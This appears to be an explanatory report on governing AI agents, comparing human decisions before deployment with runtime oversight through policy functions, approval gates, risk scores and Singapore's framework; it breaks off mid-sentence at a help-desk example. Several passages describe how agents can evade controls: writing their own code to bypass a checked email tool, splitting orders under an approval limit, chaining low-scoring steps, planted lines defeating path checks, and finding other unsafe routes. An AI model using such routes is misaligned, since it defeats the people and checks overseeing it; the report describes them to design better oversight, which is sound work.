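# Dividing control of AI agents between human decisions before deployment and oversight during operation

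## What can be decided before an agent starts work and what happens while it runs

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions with tools, such as a database, a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. An organisation that deploys an agent, meaning that it puts the agent to work on real tasks, data or systems, can control it in two ways. The first is through pre-deployment decisions, in which people decide whether to use the agent, for what, with which permissions and limits, after which tests, and under which owner. The second is through runtime oversight, in which a person or software checks, pauses, corrects or stops the agent while it works.

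Nearly everyone who writes about agents wants both human decisions before deployment and oversight during operation. They disagree about which controls belong at which stage, whether people can do the checking assigned to them, and whether the person responsible is also the one who had control.

### A report and an email

Suppose a manager needs a quarterly report emailed to her colleagues by Friday. Ordinary workflow software can do this. A programmer writes the steps once, and every quarter the software reads the same tables, fills in the same template and sends the result to the same list. Anyone can read the steps beforehand to see what will happen.

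*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent told to "prepare a quarterly report", whose language model picks the steps as it goes along. The agent might read customer records, query financial databases, look up competitors on the web, draw charts and email the result. Given the same instruction again, it might do something else, because a language model's output is partly random and each result affects the choice of the next step. The number of steps also varies, and Kaptein and his colleagues have seen anything from a handful to thousands. Because of this variation, there is no single behaviour to verify in advance.

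Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes the same process as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs input from a person.

An agent's execution path is the sequence of steps it has taken so far on a task. Some harms arise only from a combination of steps. Reading the customer database is harmless on its own, and so is emailing a report that a manager asked for. But an agent that reads the database and then emails someone outside the company may be leaking data, and a reviewer who looks at either step alone will miss it. Software can check a proposed action against the execution path, but only if somebody anticipated the dangerous combination.

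### Four times at which people can exercise control

Control starts before deployment, when the organisation decides whether it wants an agent writing reports at all, tests it, and settles what it can access. The usual rule is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, groups least privilege with the choice of tools and the design of the sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the agent's actions can affect. The reporting agent might get a read-only account on the sales database and an email tool that delivers only to colleagues. These limits hold however the model interprets its instructions, because an agent with no means of sending email cannot send any. But Kaptein and colleagues point out that ordinary access control doesn't take into account what the agent did earlier, and that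 an agent allowed both to read the database and to send email outside the organisation has everything it needs to leak data.

The next chance comes when somebody gives the agent a task. The manager can say which figures to use and who should receive the report. She can also set an escalation trigger, a condition under which the agent must hand a decision to a person, such as two databases disagreeing about revenue. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, she could ask for a plan, edit it and approve the whole plan before the agent carries it out. A plain instruction is the weakest of these controls. Kaptein and colleagues write that telling an agent never to email customer data without approval makes such an email less likely, but nothing stops the action if the model misreads the instruction. The instruction also can't block the email if an attacker has hidden a contrary instruction in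 a web page the agent reads, which is called prompt injection.

While an agent runs, the typical controls are approval gates, where the agent must wait for a person to allow an action, automated review, where software allows or blocks each proposed action without asking a person, and the ability to stop the agent. Anthropic lets users of its apps set each type of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so that Claude can read a calendar freely but has to ask before sending an invitation. For the report, the obvious place for a gate is just before the agent sends the email. Whether the gate helps depends on what the reviewer sees. Kaptein and colleagues worry that a person under time pressure, given a large amount of context, will just click yes. They add that the agent's earlier actions may already include the violation by the time it asks for approval.

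Inspection afterwards is the last of the four. People read the logs, run audits, review incidents, and change the permissions or instructions for next time. This is too late to stop an email that has already been sent, but some faults show up only at this stage. For example, the agent might leave one sales region out of the report every quarter because that region's data arrives late. Each omission has a reasonable explanation, but after a year the board has a false picture of the business. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) emphasize faults like this, which become visible only across many actions.

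### Why more automation leaves less to watch

None of this began with language models. From the 1960s the engineer Thomas Sheridan studied people who supervise machines that mostly run themselves, and he broke their job into five functions. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, define them for settings such as aircraft, power plants and undersea vehicles:

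- **Plan:** decide what the computer should control, and when to shut it down.
- **Teach** (the 1984 report has "instruct"): program that plan into the computer.
- **Monitor:** watch the normal automatic operation and make small adjustments.
- **Intervene:** break into the automatic operation to stop a task, start another or deal with an emergency.
- **Learn:** take from experience whatever will improve the next plan.

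The timing of the supervisor's functions matters more than their exact number. In a later account published by the ergonomics society HFES, Sheridan lists six because he counts diagnosing a problem separately. Supervisors make adjustments at very short intervals while monitoring. They return to instructing the computer after a longer interval, when they intervene, and they apply the lessons of experience to planning only after a long delay. For the reporting agent, planning and teaching take place before deployment and again when the manager gives the task. Monitoring and intervening happen while the agent runs, and learning happens during the inspection afterwards.

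Baum and colleagues conclude from this scheme that the more a process runs by itself, the more of the supervisor's useful work moves to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterward. Part of the reason is that a manager who approves every database query and chart spends the time the agent was there to save.

People are also bad at monitoring. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. She added that operators will not check an automatic system well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and considers more factors,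 nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules, so the supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has usually been right. Sheridan and Hennessy mention an early example, a 1982 study in which fairly inexperienced operators could either do a task themselves or hand it to a computer algorithm. They might choose the algorithm even when the evidence available to them showed that they were better and faster at the task. Theory predicted that novices would instead distrust an unfamiliar system, and the workshop report describes the evidence on trust as conflicting.

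The half-hour limit applies to people watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Someone who approves an agent's actions all afternoon instead faces a steady stream of requests, nearly all of which should be approved. Attention seems to fail there too. Anthropic reports that users sometimes start ignoring the prompts when a task takes dozens of actions. Bainbridge recommended alarms for rare events, but also asked who would notice when the alarm broke. For frequent approval requests, the natural remedy is to make fewer of them and choose them better, which somebody has to decide how to do in advance.

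Intervening also gets harder. Bainbridge's operators were supposed to take over when something went wrong, which is when the work demands the most skill, but they had lost skill because the machine did the ordinary work. A manager who has not prepared a quarterly report herself for two years is in a similar position when an odd figure appears in one.

### Why the line between the two is blurred

Many controls combine a decision made before deployment with a check during operation. Suppose the finance director decides in March that the agent must ask before it emails anyone outside the company. In June, the agent needs to send such an email, so it stops and asks the person on duty. But if the director forgot to include file-sharing links in the rule, the agent can share one without asking, and the person on duty never gets the chance to object.

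Koch therefore wants every control to name an accountable owner and the record it will leave. Kaptein and colleagues take a similar view of human approval. They treat it as a step that a policy requires, and they place the governance in the policy itself, which specifies when to ask for approval, what to show the reviewer and what approval permits.

Later changes to an agent can also undo decisions made before deployment. Anthropic divides an agent into four components: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails the model operates under), the tools, and the environment (where the agent runs and which files and systems it can reach). What the agent does depends on all four. If a company approves an agent in March and an employee adds a web search tool in July, or rewrites the standing instructions to make the reports shorter, the company is now running an agent that nobody has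 tested and that the March approval didn't cover. The employee may not realize that the change has reopened the decision.

Sometimes the change comes from the agent. An agent that can run code can write its own function for sending email and bypass the email tool that contains the company's check. Kaptein and colleagues called this an emerging concern in March 2026, reasoning that most agents in companies could not run code without restrictions. The concern is less remote for coding agents, which write and run code as their ordinary work. Behavioural drift is the general term for unplanned change in what an agent does after deployment, and no decision made beforehand can rule it out.

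Writers disagree about what "runtime" covers. Koch uses the word only for the moment of execution. Baum and colleagues use it for the whole engagement, from the instruction through the agent's actions to the inspection, so they count writing a careful instruction as a form of runtime oversight. In the narrower sense used here, runtime oversight covers only what happens while the agent is working.

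### Control, answerability, blame and liability

Suppose an agent emails a client a report that contains another client's figures. The administrator who connected the email tool, the manager who set the task and the colleague who clicked "approve" each had some control, because each could have shaped or stopped what the agent did. Asking which of them is responsible combines at least three separate questions.

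Answerability is the duty to explain and justify what happened, whether or not one is to blame. Blame is appropriate only where someone was at fault and has no good excuse. Liability is the legal duty to pay for the harm or bear a penalty. These can fall on different people. The manager may owe both clients an explanation even though she took every reasonable precaution. The company may have to pay although no employee did anything blameworthy. The colleague who approved the email may get most of the blame, despite having had perhaps ten seconds to review it and no way to see which database the figures came from. Baum and colleagues base a theory on the distinction between answerability and blame, in which a person can be answerable without being at fault. They treat who must compensate whom as a separate question.

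The best-known problem in this area is the responsibility gap, which arises when nobody seems responsible for a harm because nobody controlled or foresaw the act that caused it. The idea goes back to 2004, when Andreas Matthias asked in *The responsibility gap* who should answer for machines that learn. He started from the principle that a person can be responsible only for what she controls, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. This works well for ordinary machines, because the operating manual describes what the machine will do and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. A user who burns her house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

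A machine that changes its own rules in use breaks this arrangement. Matthias imagined a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer can say that the lift had altered its own settings since delivery and that nobody could have predicted this. The same problem arises when a vehicle on Mars learns which terrain is safe and then drives into a hole, although the operator gave no such command and the programmer's algorithm was sound. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. He did not think human supervision could close the gap. He gave the example of a machine that diagnoses cancer where no pathologist is available, which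 nobody would need if an expert could check every such machine.

An agent built on a language model can raise the same problem without learning anything on the job, since its path can differ from one run to the next. But the argument shows only that nobody controlled the particular act. People did control the decision to install the lift, and Matthias conceded in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without adequate warning of the dangers. People have far more of this earlier control over the reporting agent, because somebody chose its tools, its permissions and the place of the approval gate. The main disagreement is over whether that control is enough to make someone answerable, blameworthy or liable. Matthias's argument does not settle this, because he mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together.

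Three questions therefore apply to any agent at work. Who decides what, and at which of the four times? Who can stop the agent, and would that person find out soon enough to do it? If harm still results, who has to answer for it, and did that person have any control over what went wrong?

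## Which rules can be checked in advance: a purchasing agent and a reporting agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to do its purchasing. The company will want the agent to buy only from approved vendors, ask before spending a lot, and treat suppliers fairly. Software can check some demands before the agent starts, others only once the agent proposes an action, and some not at all. Koch offers a method for sorting them, with a purchasing agent as his example. Kaptein and colleagues write rules as mathematical functions and ask what information each function needs. Their approach can be applied to the reporting agent.

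### Koch's purchasing agent

Koch starts from standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. Such standards set aims, and an organisation can satisfy one while its agent still lacks any meaningful control at runtime. His remedy is to rewrite each aim as a control with seven parts:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

Here *a* is the actor (a person, an agent or a sub-agent), *x* is the action, and *r* is the resource or outside effect that needs protection. The condition φ states when the control applies. The decision δ is whether to allow the action, deny it, escalate it to a person, only log it, or rewrite it. ε is the evidence that the control must leave behind, and *o* is the accountable owner.

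Koch's purchasing agent searches vendor catalogues, compares quotes, drafts purchase orders and sends requests for approval. One of the company's rules is that purchases above EUR 5,000 need human approval (the figure is Koch's illustration and isn't in any standard). The rule can be divided into seven parts. The actor is the purchasing agent, the action is issuing an order, the resource is the company's money, the condition is a price above EUR 5,000, and the decision is to escalate. The evidence is a log of who approved what and when. The owner, who might be the head of procurement, is responsible for noticing when inflation has made the limit too low.

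Koch then gives six criteria for deciding whether software can enforce a control while the agent runs. A control suits runtime enforcement if waiting until after the action would be too late, if software can observe the relevant facts beforehand, if somebody can write the rule precisely, if applying it takes little social or ethical judgment, if mistakes are hard to undo, and if the log will show clearly what the control did. He calls these heuristics and doesn't weight them, so two reviewers could reach different conclusions about the same control.

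The EUR 5,000 limit does well on all six. The price is on the order before it goes out, comparing it with the limit takes no judgment, and a company can't easily withdraw an order that a supplier has begun to fill. The approver judges whether the purchase is worth the money, so the software only has to identify which orders need approval.

Koch also requires the ranking of suppliers to remain fair, explainable and contestable, a requirement that does badly on almost every criterion. Suppose the agent ranks a new supplier last because it has no delivery record. Whether that is unfair depends on what the company thinks it owes newcomers, and nobody can tell from a single ranking whether the agent treats all of them this way. A programmer could substitute a precise rule, such as that no supplier may win more than 40% of orders, and software could enforce it every time. But the best supplier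 might deserve 60%, and the agent could stay under the cap and still rank every newcomer last. Koch warns against controls like this, which narrow a broad requirement into a misleading heuristic. He would address fairness when designing the ranking, and afterwards through periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

His five requirements come out as follows:

| Requirement | Suits runtime? | Before the agent starts | While it runs | Afterwards |
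|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors receive orders | High | Restrict the vendor directory | Check the vendor's ID before creating an order | Keep a signed trace of the decision |
| Purchases above EUR 5,000 need approval | High | Set the limit | Stop at an approval gate and check the approver's identity | Keep the approval log |
| The agent reaches only the systems it needs | High to medium | Issue narrow credentials | Authorise specific tools and actions | Keep logs of access and refusals |
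| Supplier ranking is fair, explainable and contestable | Low | Design the ranking | No automatic check | Audit regularly; people review exceptions |
| Every action that changes something can be traced and replayed | Medium to high | Decide what to record | Record each action | Store and replay the records |

Rules that are best checked during operation also depend on choices made before deployment. Koch notes that a vendor list is far easier to enforce if the agent has only purchasing tools and limited credentials. An agent with a web browser and a company card could buy from anyone without creating a purchase order for the software to check.

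Splitting a purchase can also avoid the approval limit. An agent that needs EUR 6,000 worth of laptops can place two orders for EUR 3,000 each, and neither requires approval. The agent may do this without meaning to evade the limit, for example because it is ordering for two departments. Koch's condition φ can include context such as earlier orders, but his sample rule applies to each purchase separately.

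The limit can also change. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes "authority creep" in financial services. Companies gradually relax confirmation requirements and raise thresholds until an agent has high-risk powers under rules written for a cautious pilot. Joshi and colleagues want the threshold to be part of the policy, so that raising it requires authorisation and leaves a record.

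### Rules that depend on the path

To catch the two laptop orders, the software has to look at what the agent has already done. Kaptein and colleagues build this into their definition of a policy. Each policy *j* is a function

πⱼ(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

*A* is the agent, with a registered record of its purpose, risk class, owner and tools. *P* is the execution path so far. *s* is the proposed next action, including its type and input but not its result, since the agent hasn't taken it yet. Σ is a state shared across all the company's agents, for facts that no single path contains. The output is the probability that taking the action would violate the policy. A rule against splitting orders could return 1 whenever a new order would bring the total for one vendor above EUR 5,000 with no approval on the path. If two purchasing agents might split an order between them, the rule would also need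 Σ.

The function must be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output. Otherwise an auditor could not rerun the evaluation and get the score that led to a decision. If one model reviews another model's action, Kaptein and colleagues count that review as one more step on the path.

The definition also distinguishes the common kinds of control precisely. An instruction in a prompt isn't a policy function, because it doesn't evaluate any action. Access control is a very simple policy function that returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't. It ignores the path, the content of the action and the shared state. Runtime evaluation can use all four inputs. Many products still rely on prompt instructions, the weakest of these controls. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classifies 14 layers of policy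 in agent products, and in 5 of them the only safeguard is that the model is supposed to obey its written instructions.

Kaptein and colleagues give eight sample policies:

| Policy | What it returns | Inputs | Before the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent integrity | 1 if the agent's definition no longer matches the fingerprint taken at registration | A | Yes |
| Documentation | 1 if the purpose, risk class or owner is missing | A | Yes |
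| Time restriction | 1 outside the hours permitted for the agent's risk class | A | Yes |
| Personal data | 1 if the action would access personal data and no classification step came first | P, s | No |
| Approval | 1 if a high-risk agent proposes an external action with no human approval on the path | A, P, s | No |
| Data exfiltration | For data going outside, the highest sensitivity touched so far divided by the top of the scale; otherwise 0 | P, s, Σ | No |
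| Information barrier | 1 if the agent has touched data on one side of a barrier and the action involves the other side | A, P, s, Σ | No |
| Execution bounds | A score that rises with the number of steps and reaches 1 at the maximum | P | No |

Only the first three rules can be checked before a task starts. The other five depend on the agent's path, its proposed action, or both, and at that point the path is empty and no action has been proposed. The information barrier is the hardest case because the relevant fact may be on another agent's path, as in a bank that must keep its advisory and trading sides apart.

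Even the three early checks can go out of date. A fingerprint taken at the start of a task won't show that the agent rewrote one of its tools halfway through. An agent that starts work at 16:50 may still be running after a 17:00 limit, so a company has to check the time again during the task to enforce the limit.

People still write all eight rules beforehand, which is normal. Of the 14 product layers mentioned above, 11 use rules fixed before deployment.

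### Scoring an outside email

Several policies may apply to the same action, so Kaptein and colleagues combine their outputs into one score:

v = 1 − Π(1 − πⱼ)

The symbol Π means that the terms for all the policies are multiplied together. Each term 1 − πⱼ is the chance that the action respects policy *j*. The product is meant to be the chance that the action respects every policy, and v the chance that it breaks at least one.

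Suppose the reporting agent is registered as high-risk. It has read data of sensitivity 3 on a scale that ends at 5, it has used 20 of its 200 permitted steps, and it now proposes to email the report to someone outside the company. Nobody has approved this. Three policies return something other than 0:

- **Approval:** 1, because no approval is on the path.
- **Data exfiltration:** 3/5 = 0.6.
- **Execution bounds:** 20/200 = 0.1.

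The combined score is v = 1 − (0 × 0.4 × 0.9) = 1. One certain violation makes the score 1, whatever the other policies return.

Now suppose the software pauses the agent and a manager approves the email. Her approval becomes a step on the path, so the approval policy returns 0, and the score falls to v = 1 − (1 × 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.64. (The extra step changes only the third decimal.)

What happens next depends on thresholds the company has set. The software can let the action pass, block it and end the task, or "steer", which means pausing to ask for approval, alerting someone or giving the agent a hint. If the company blocks everything above 0.5, the email is blocked even with the manager's approval. If it blocks only above 0.7, the email can go out.

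The approval policy applies only to high-risk agents. A low-risk agent that has read the same data and proposes the same email scores 0.64 without asking anyone, so an email that a manager has checked gets the same score as one that nobody has looked at. A company could fix this by writing a data policy that takes the approval into account, but the sample policy doesn't.

### Whether 0.64 is a probability

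The sensitivity labels are ranks, so 3/5 is hard to interpret as the probability of a violation. If the company adds a sixth level for documents that this agent never touches, 0.6 becomes 0.5 and v falls from 0.64 to 0.55, although the email is the same. The step count is even harder to interpret as a probability, because an agent at step 20 has no chance of breaking a 200-step limit with its next action, yet the policy returns 0.1.

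Kaptein and colleagues call calibration the central open problem. Solving it would take records of many agent runs in which people had judged which actions were violations, and the researchers say such records don't yet exist at the necessary scale. Until the problem is solved, the score is a rough measure of seriousness.

Multiplying the terms also assumes, though Kaptein and colleagues never say so, that whether an action breaks one policy is independent of whether it breaks another, given what the software knows. Rules about data leaks tend to overlap. If the legal and security departments each write the 0.6 rule, the combined score rises from 0.6 to 0.84, though there is still only one possible leak. With ten policies that each return 0.1, the formula gives about 0.65. The true chance of at least one violation could be as low as 0.1, if the ten violations always occurred together, or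 as high as 1, if no two ever did. Kaptein and colleagues warn that many low scores can block an action that no single policy would have blocked. They recommend running a new policy in a mode that only logs its results before letting it block actions.

The scores then count against a company-wide limit, the risk budget *B*. The aim is to get as much useful work as possible from all the agents while keeping the expected sum of their final scores, one per task, at or below *B*. The aim includes useful work because software that blocked every task would meet any budget. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of *B* = 0.1, which means the company tolerates an expected 0.1 policy-violating tasks completing at any moment.

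With the sample policies, this budget gives odd results. One harmless task that ends at its 20th step scores 0.1 and uses up the whole allowance. A task that leaks data may hardly count, because only the last step's score enters the sum. If the reporting agent sends an email that scores 0.64 and then saves a copy of the report in an internal folder, the data policy returns 0 for the save, and the task adds about 0.11 to the sum. Using the highest score on the path would be an easy improvement.

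So before the first task, people have to label the data, pick the 200 steps, and choose the scores at which to pause or block, and a risk officer has to set *B*. Kaptein and colleagues suggest templates so that a compliance officer can choose the parameters without programming. Their registration record names an owner for each agent but, unlike Koch's seven parts, not for each rule. The person who runs the reporting agent may have had no say in whether customer data was labeled 3 or 5.

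### Is runtime evaluation the general case?

Kaptein and colleagues describe access control as a special case of runtime evaluation. This is mathematically correct, because a function may ignore some of its inputs. But their claim that a policy which depends on earlier steps can be enforced only at runtime is too strong. A company that gives its agent no way to email outsiders has enforced the rule against emailing them sensitive data, on every possible path, before the agent starts. This also blocks every harmless outside email, but that doesn't matter for an agent that sends reports only to colleagues. Singapore's government framework for agents likewise favors fixed limits where they are sufficient. Runtime evaluation becomes necessary when the agent needs to both handle sensitive data and email outsiders, and the company wants to forbid only the combination.

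Some rules about paths also allow a proof in advance. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that starts from labels on files. In one example, a company marks its inventory file as sensitive and everything else as public. The agent uploads a harmless report, and the monitor allows it. Then the agent copies the inventory into the report file, which takes on the sensitive label, and the monitor blocks the identical upload command. Sistla and colleagues write their rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A company can therefore prove before deployment that its policy never permits certain sequences, such as network access after the agent has read a sensitive file, however many steps come in between. The monitor still has to check each action as it arrives, and the proof can't help if somebody labelled the inventory as public.

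Other requirements can't be checked by a function that scores proposed actions. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, an agent may install software on condition that it then notifies the company's head of information security. If the agent never sends the notice, there is no proposed action to score. Their prototype records the duty when it permits the installation, sets a deadline, and alerts someone if the deadline passes. It can also waive a duty, such as a bank's duty to report a large payment when the customer is legally exempt. Neither design can handle fair supplier ranking, because nobody knows how to write a function for it.

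### Tests of similar rules

Neither Koch nor Kaptein and colleagues ran experiments, as both acknowledge. Other researchers have tested similar rules, with mixed results.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public test of attacks on agents, and applied five general rules. One rule required prior approval for any destructive action. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs, and 79.2% of the harmless runs in the banking tasks. The recordings contained no approvals, so a rule that required one flagged every risky type of action, and a list of keywords would have worked equally well.

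A policy on paths is only as reliable as the record of the path, and an attacker may be able to write in that record. Kekatos and colleagues used more specific rules that checked where information such as a payee's details had come from. A single planted line defeated a simple version of this check on 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. They fixed this by tying each detail to the lookup that produced it.

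Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) got better results in *NOMOS*, and they did much of the work before any agent ran. They used a language model to turn written customer-service policies into candidate rules, then used ordinary software to look for rules that could not work. The software repaired or rejected 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones. One rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, which blocked the two tools that do the authenticating. With the remaining rules in force, the share of record-changing actions that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer, while task success held steady or improved.

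In a banking test with 16 tasks, the rules reduced the agent's success rate from 79.2% to 70.8% when there was no attack. One rule allowed payments only to accounts the user had named or paid before, so it blocked payment of a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only on the bill.

Blocking bad actions also doesn't ensure that the work gets done safely. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which software blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and it fits poorly with the airline result of Yu and colleagues, who used a related benchmark. Kaptein and colleagues also warn that a restriction may push an agent onto a path nobody anticipated.

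### Whether every action reaches the check

None of these rules helps if the agent can act without triggering them. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, in which the agent chooses whether to consult the policy software, from enforced compliance, in which every action must pass through it. Only enforced compliance gives a guarantee, and they present it as an assumption about how the company has built the system. An agent that can run code may bypass the software by calling a tool directly or starting a separate process. If the software treats running a script as one step, it also can't detect what the script does. For high-risk uses, Kaptein and colleagues would restrict the agent's ability to run code or confine it to a sandbox.

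They also assume that the agent isn't planning around the rules. They consider this assumption reasonable for the agents of March 2026, but fragile. An agent with a long memory and access to its own scores could learn to reach a forbidden result through steps that each score low.

Two of the three authors, Kaptein and Khan, list the Dutch company Kyvvu as an affiliation. Kyvvu sells software of the kind they recommend, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion that access control isn't enough. According to IO+'s *Keeping AI agents in check* (2026), its product compares each action with everything the agent has already done in the task, then allows it, gives a warning or blocks it. Banks, insurers and other firms may still need such a product, and the paper describes it openly. Kyvvu raised €1 million in August 2026 and already has customers in Dutch finance, insurance and health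 care.

Version 0.4.1 of Kyvvu's engine, which Kyvvu calls the reference implementation of the paper, is simpler than the paper's mathematics. Each rule returns only pass or fail, and each failure carries a severity that someone chose. By default, the engine uses the worst severity as the score and doesn't multiply anything, which avoids counting the same leak twice. A score of 1 blocks the action. A score between 0 and 1 produces a warning but allows the action, so a score of 0.64 would not stop the email.

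Enforcement depends largely on the customer's programmers. To connect a Python agent to Kyvvu, they wrap each function they want to check or attach a handler to LangChain, a common toolkit for building agents. A function that nobody wrapped goes unchecked. When the engine blocks a step, it raises an error, but the surrounding program can catch the error and continue. In this setup the engine also runs inside the agent's own process, an arrangement that Kaptein and colleagues criticise in ordinary guardrails.

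The policy software can also fail. Kaptein and colleagues write that where a regulator requires guarantees, the only acceptable default is for agents to stop when the software is unavailable. Version 0.4.1 instead allowed every step by default if the engine couldn't load any policies, and a customer who wanted the agents to stop had to change a setting beforehand.

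## How an organisation sorts tasks by risk: Singapore's framework and an IT help desk

Koch's method for sorting rules assumes that the company has already assigned its purchasing to an agent. Someone must first decide which tasks an agent may do and how closely people will supervise each one. Singapore's government has published advice on these decisions, including the case of a company that put an agent in charge of its IT help desk.

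The advice comes from the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. Its parent ministry, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), launched the first version in January. Version 1.5, which draws on comments from more than 60 companies, followed in May and was updated in June. The framework is meant for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them.

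Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The MP Sylvia Lim asked what would lead the government to turn the code into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. In its reply of 6 May, MDDI (2026) did not say what would, but promised to keep monitoring how each sector uses agents. By October the government was reviewing its frameworks because agents were becoming more autonomous, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

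Under the framework's four dimensions, an organisation should assess and bound the risks upfront, make humans meaningfully accountable, implement technical controls, and enable end users to act responsibly. IMDA wants organisations to work through all four more than once, so that an anomaly found during operation leads them to reassess the original decision.

### Weighing a task

IMDA treats risk as a function of impact (how bad a failure would be) and likelihood (how probable it is). It lists five factors for each, with examples:

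| Factor | Affects | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error | Impact | Summarising internal meetings | Carrying out financial transactions |
| Sensitive data | Impact | Public information only | Personal data about customers |
| Access to outside systems | Impact | Internal or sandboxed tools | Sending data to third parties |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reading a database | Changing it |
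| Reversibility | Impact | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing people outside |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Following a set procedure | Choosing every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Listing action points from a transcript | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| Exposure to outside systems | Likelihood | A knowledge base run by trusted staff | The open web |
| Who runs the agent | Likelihood | The organisation itself | A vendor that discloses little |
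| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent working in sequence | Several agents that hand work to each other |

Outside systems appear twice because an agent with web access can both leak data and pick up malicious instructions. Like Koch, IMDA gives no weights, and it also sets no cut-off, so careful reviewers could disagree about the same task. A reviewer may conclude that the task doesn't need an agent and that ordinary workflow software would do it better.

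### What people settle first and what they leave for later

Once an organisation has chosen a task, IMDA wants it to apply least privilege and to prefer fixed limits over instructions. People also shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, describes a strict version of this in one of the framework's case studies. Before each monthly payroll run, its head of human resources issues the payroll agent a digital credential. The credential lists which employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Hardware then checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it.

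Each agent should also have its own identity in a central register. IMDA says this identity should lead back to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, but of these only the human user is a person who can explain what happened. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament in November: "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us." Singapore's public sector is going further than IMDA's advice. According to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), the government technology agency GovTech is building a register of agents and the officers responsible for them.

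IMDA then recommends testing the whole workflow repeatedly, including whether the agent asks for approval when it should. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that the government added a starter kit for such tests in October. Some risk remains after all these steps, and the organisation has to decide whether it can accept that risk. IMDA doesn't set a limit or say who should decide.

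During operation, IMDA wants approval gates for high-stakes actions, for irreversible ones such as payments and permanent deletions, and for unusual ones, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own. If no approver can be reached, or the agent tries something that no approval policy covers, the system should refuse. (Kyvvu's engine did the opposite by default when it couldn't load its policies.)

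The ministry's reply to Lim stated the approval rule more strictly, saying that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. But IMDA counts sending a message as irreversible, so taken literally, the rule would bar agents from sending any email without review. Elsewhere the framework describes an agent that asks for approval only for payments above a set amount. In practice, each organisation has to decide how much irreversibility to accept.

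CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, makes fine distinctions between actions. It can read files without asking for permission. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a type of command can last for the whole project. CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious.

IMDA also recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring. GovTech began in October 2025 by giving coding agents only to its own employees, on less critical systems and without connections to outside tool servers. It then started extending them to other agencies, with contractors to follow. GovTech learned that approvals took up too much of people's attention. It now lets users run agents in a sandbox, where some commands need no approval, so a limit chosen beforehand has replaced some of the checking.

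### Which team does what

The framework suggests how to divide the work inside an organisation:

- **Leaders** set the goals, decide which uses and data to allow, and choose the approach to risk and escalation.
- **Product teams** design the agent, test it, monitor it after launch and teach people to use it.
- **Security teams** set baseline protections and try to break the system.
- **Users** attend training, follow the usage policy and report problems.

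Nobody on this list is responsible for approving an agent's actions or stopping the agent. IMDA discusses approvers at length elsewhere, but an organisation that copied the list would have to add them. The accounting and consulting firm PwC included approvers for an agent system that drafts internal reports. A use case owner in its Singapore firm is accountable for whether the system should be used and for arranging human oversight, a risk team advises on controls, and the developers handle model changes. Specialists must check and approve a draft before using it.

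### Three tickets at the Dayos help desk

Dayos, a software company based in Singapore, sells a platform called Hero that automates work in business systems such as Oracle and SAP. It replaced its own help-desk software with Hero in 45 days, saving $121,000 a year in licence fees. Hero's AI agent reads every internal IT request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person.

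Before launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on three questions. How bad would a mistake be? Can the action be undone? Is it realistic for a person to review each step? The scores produced three tiers:

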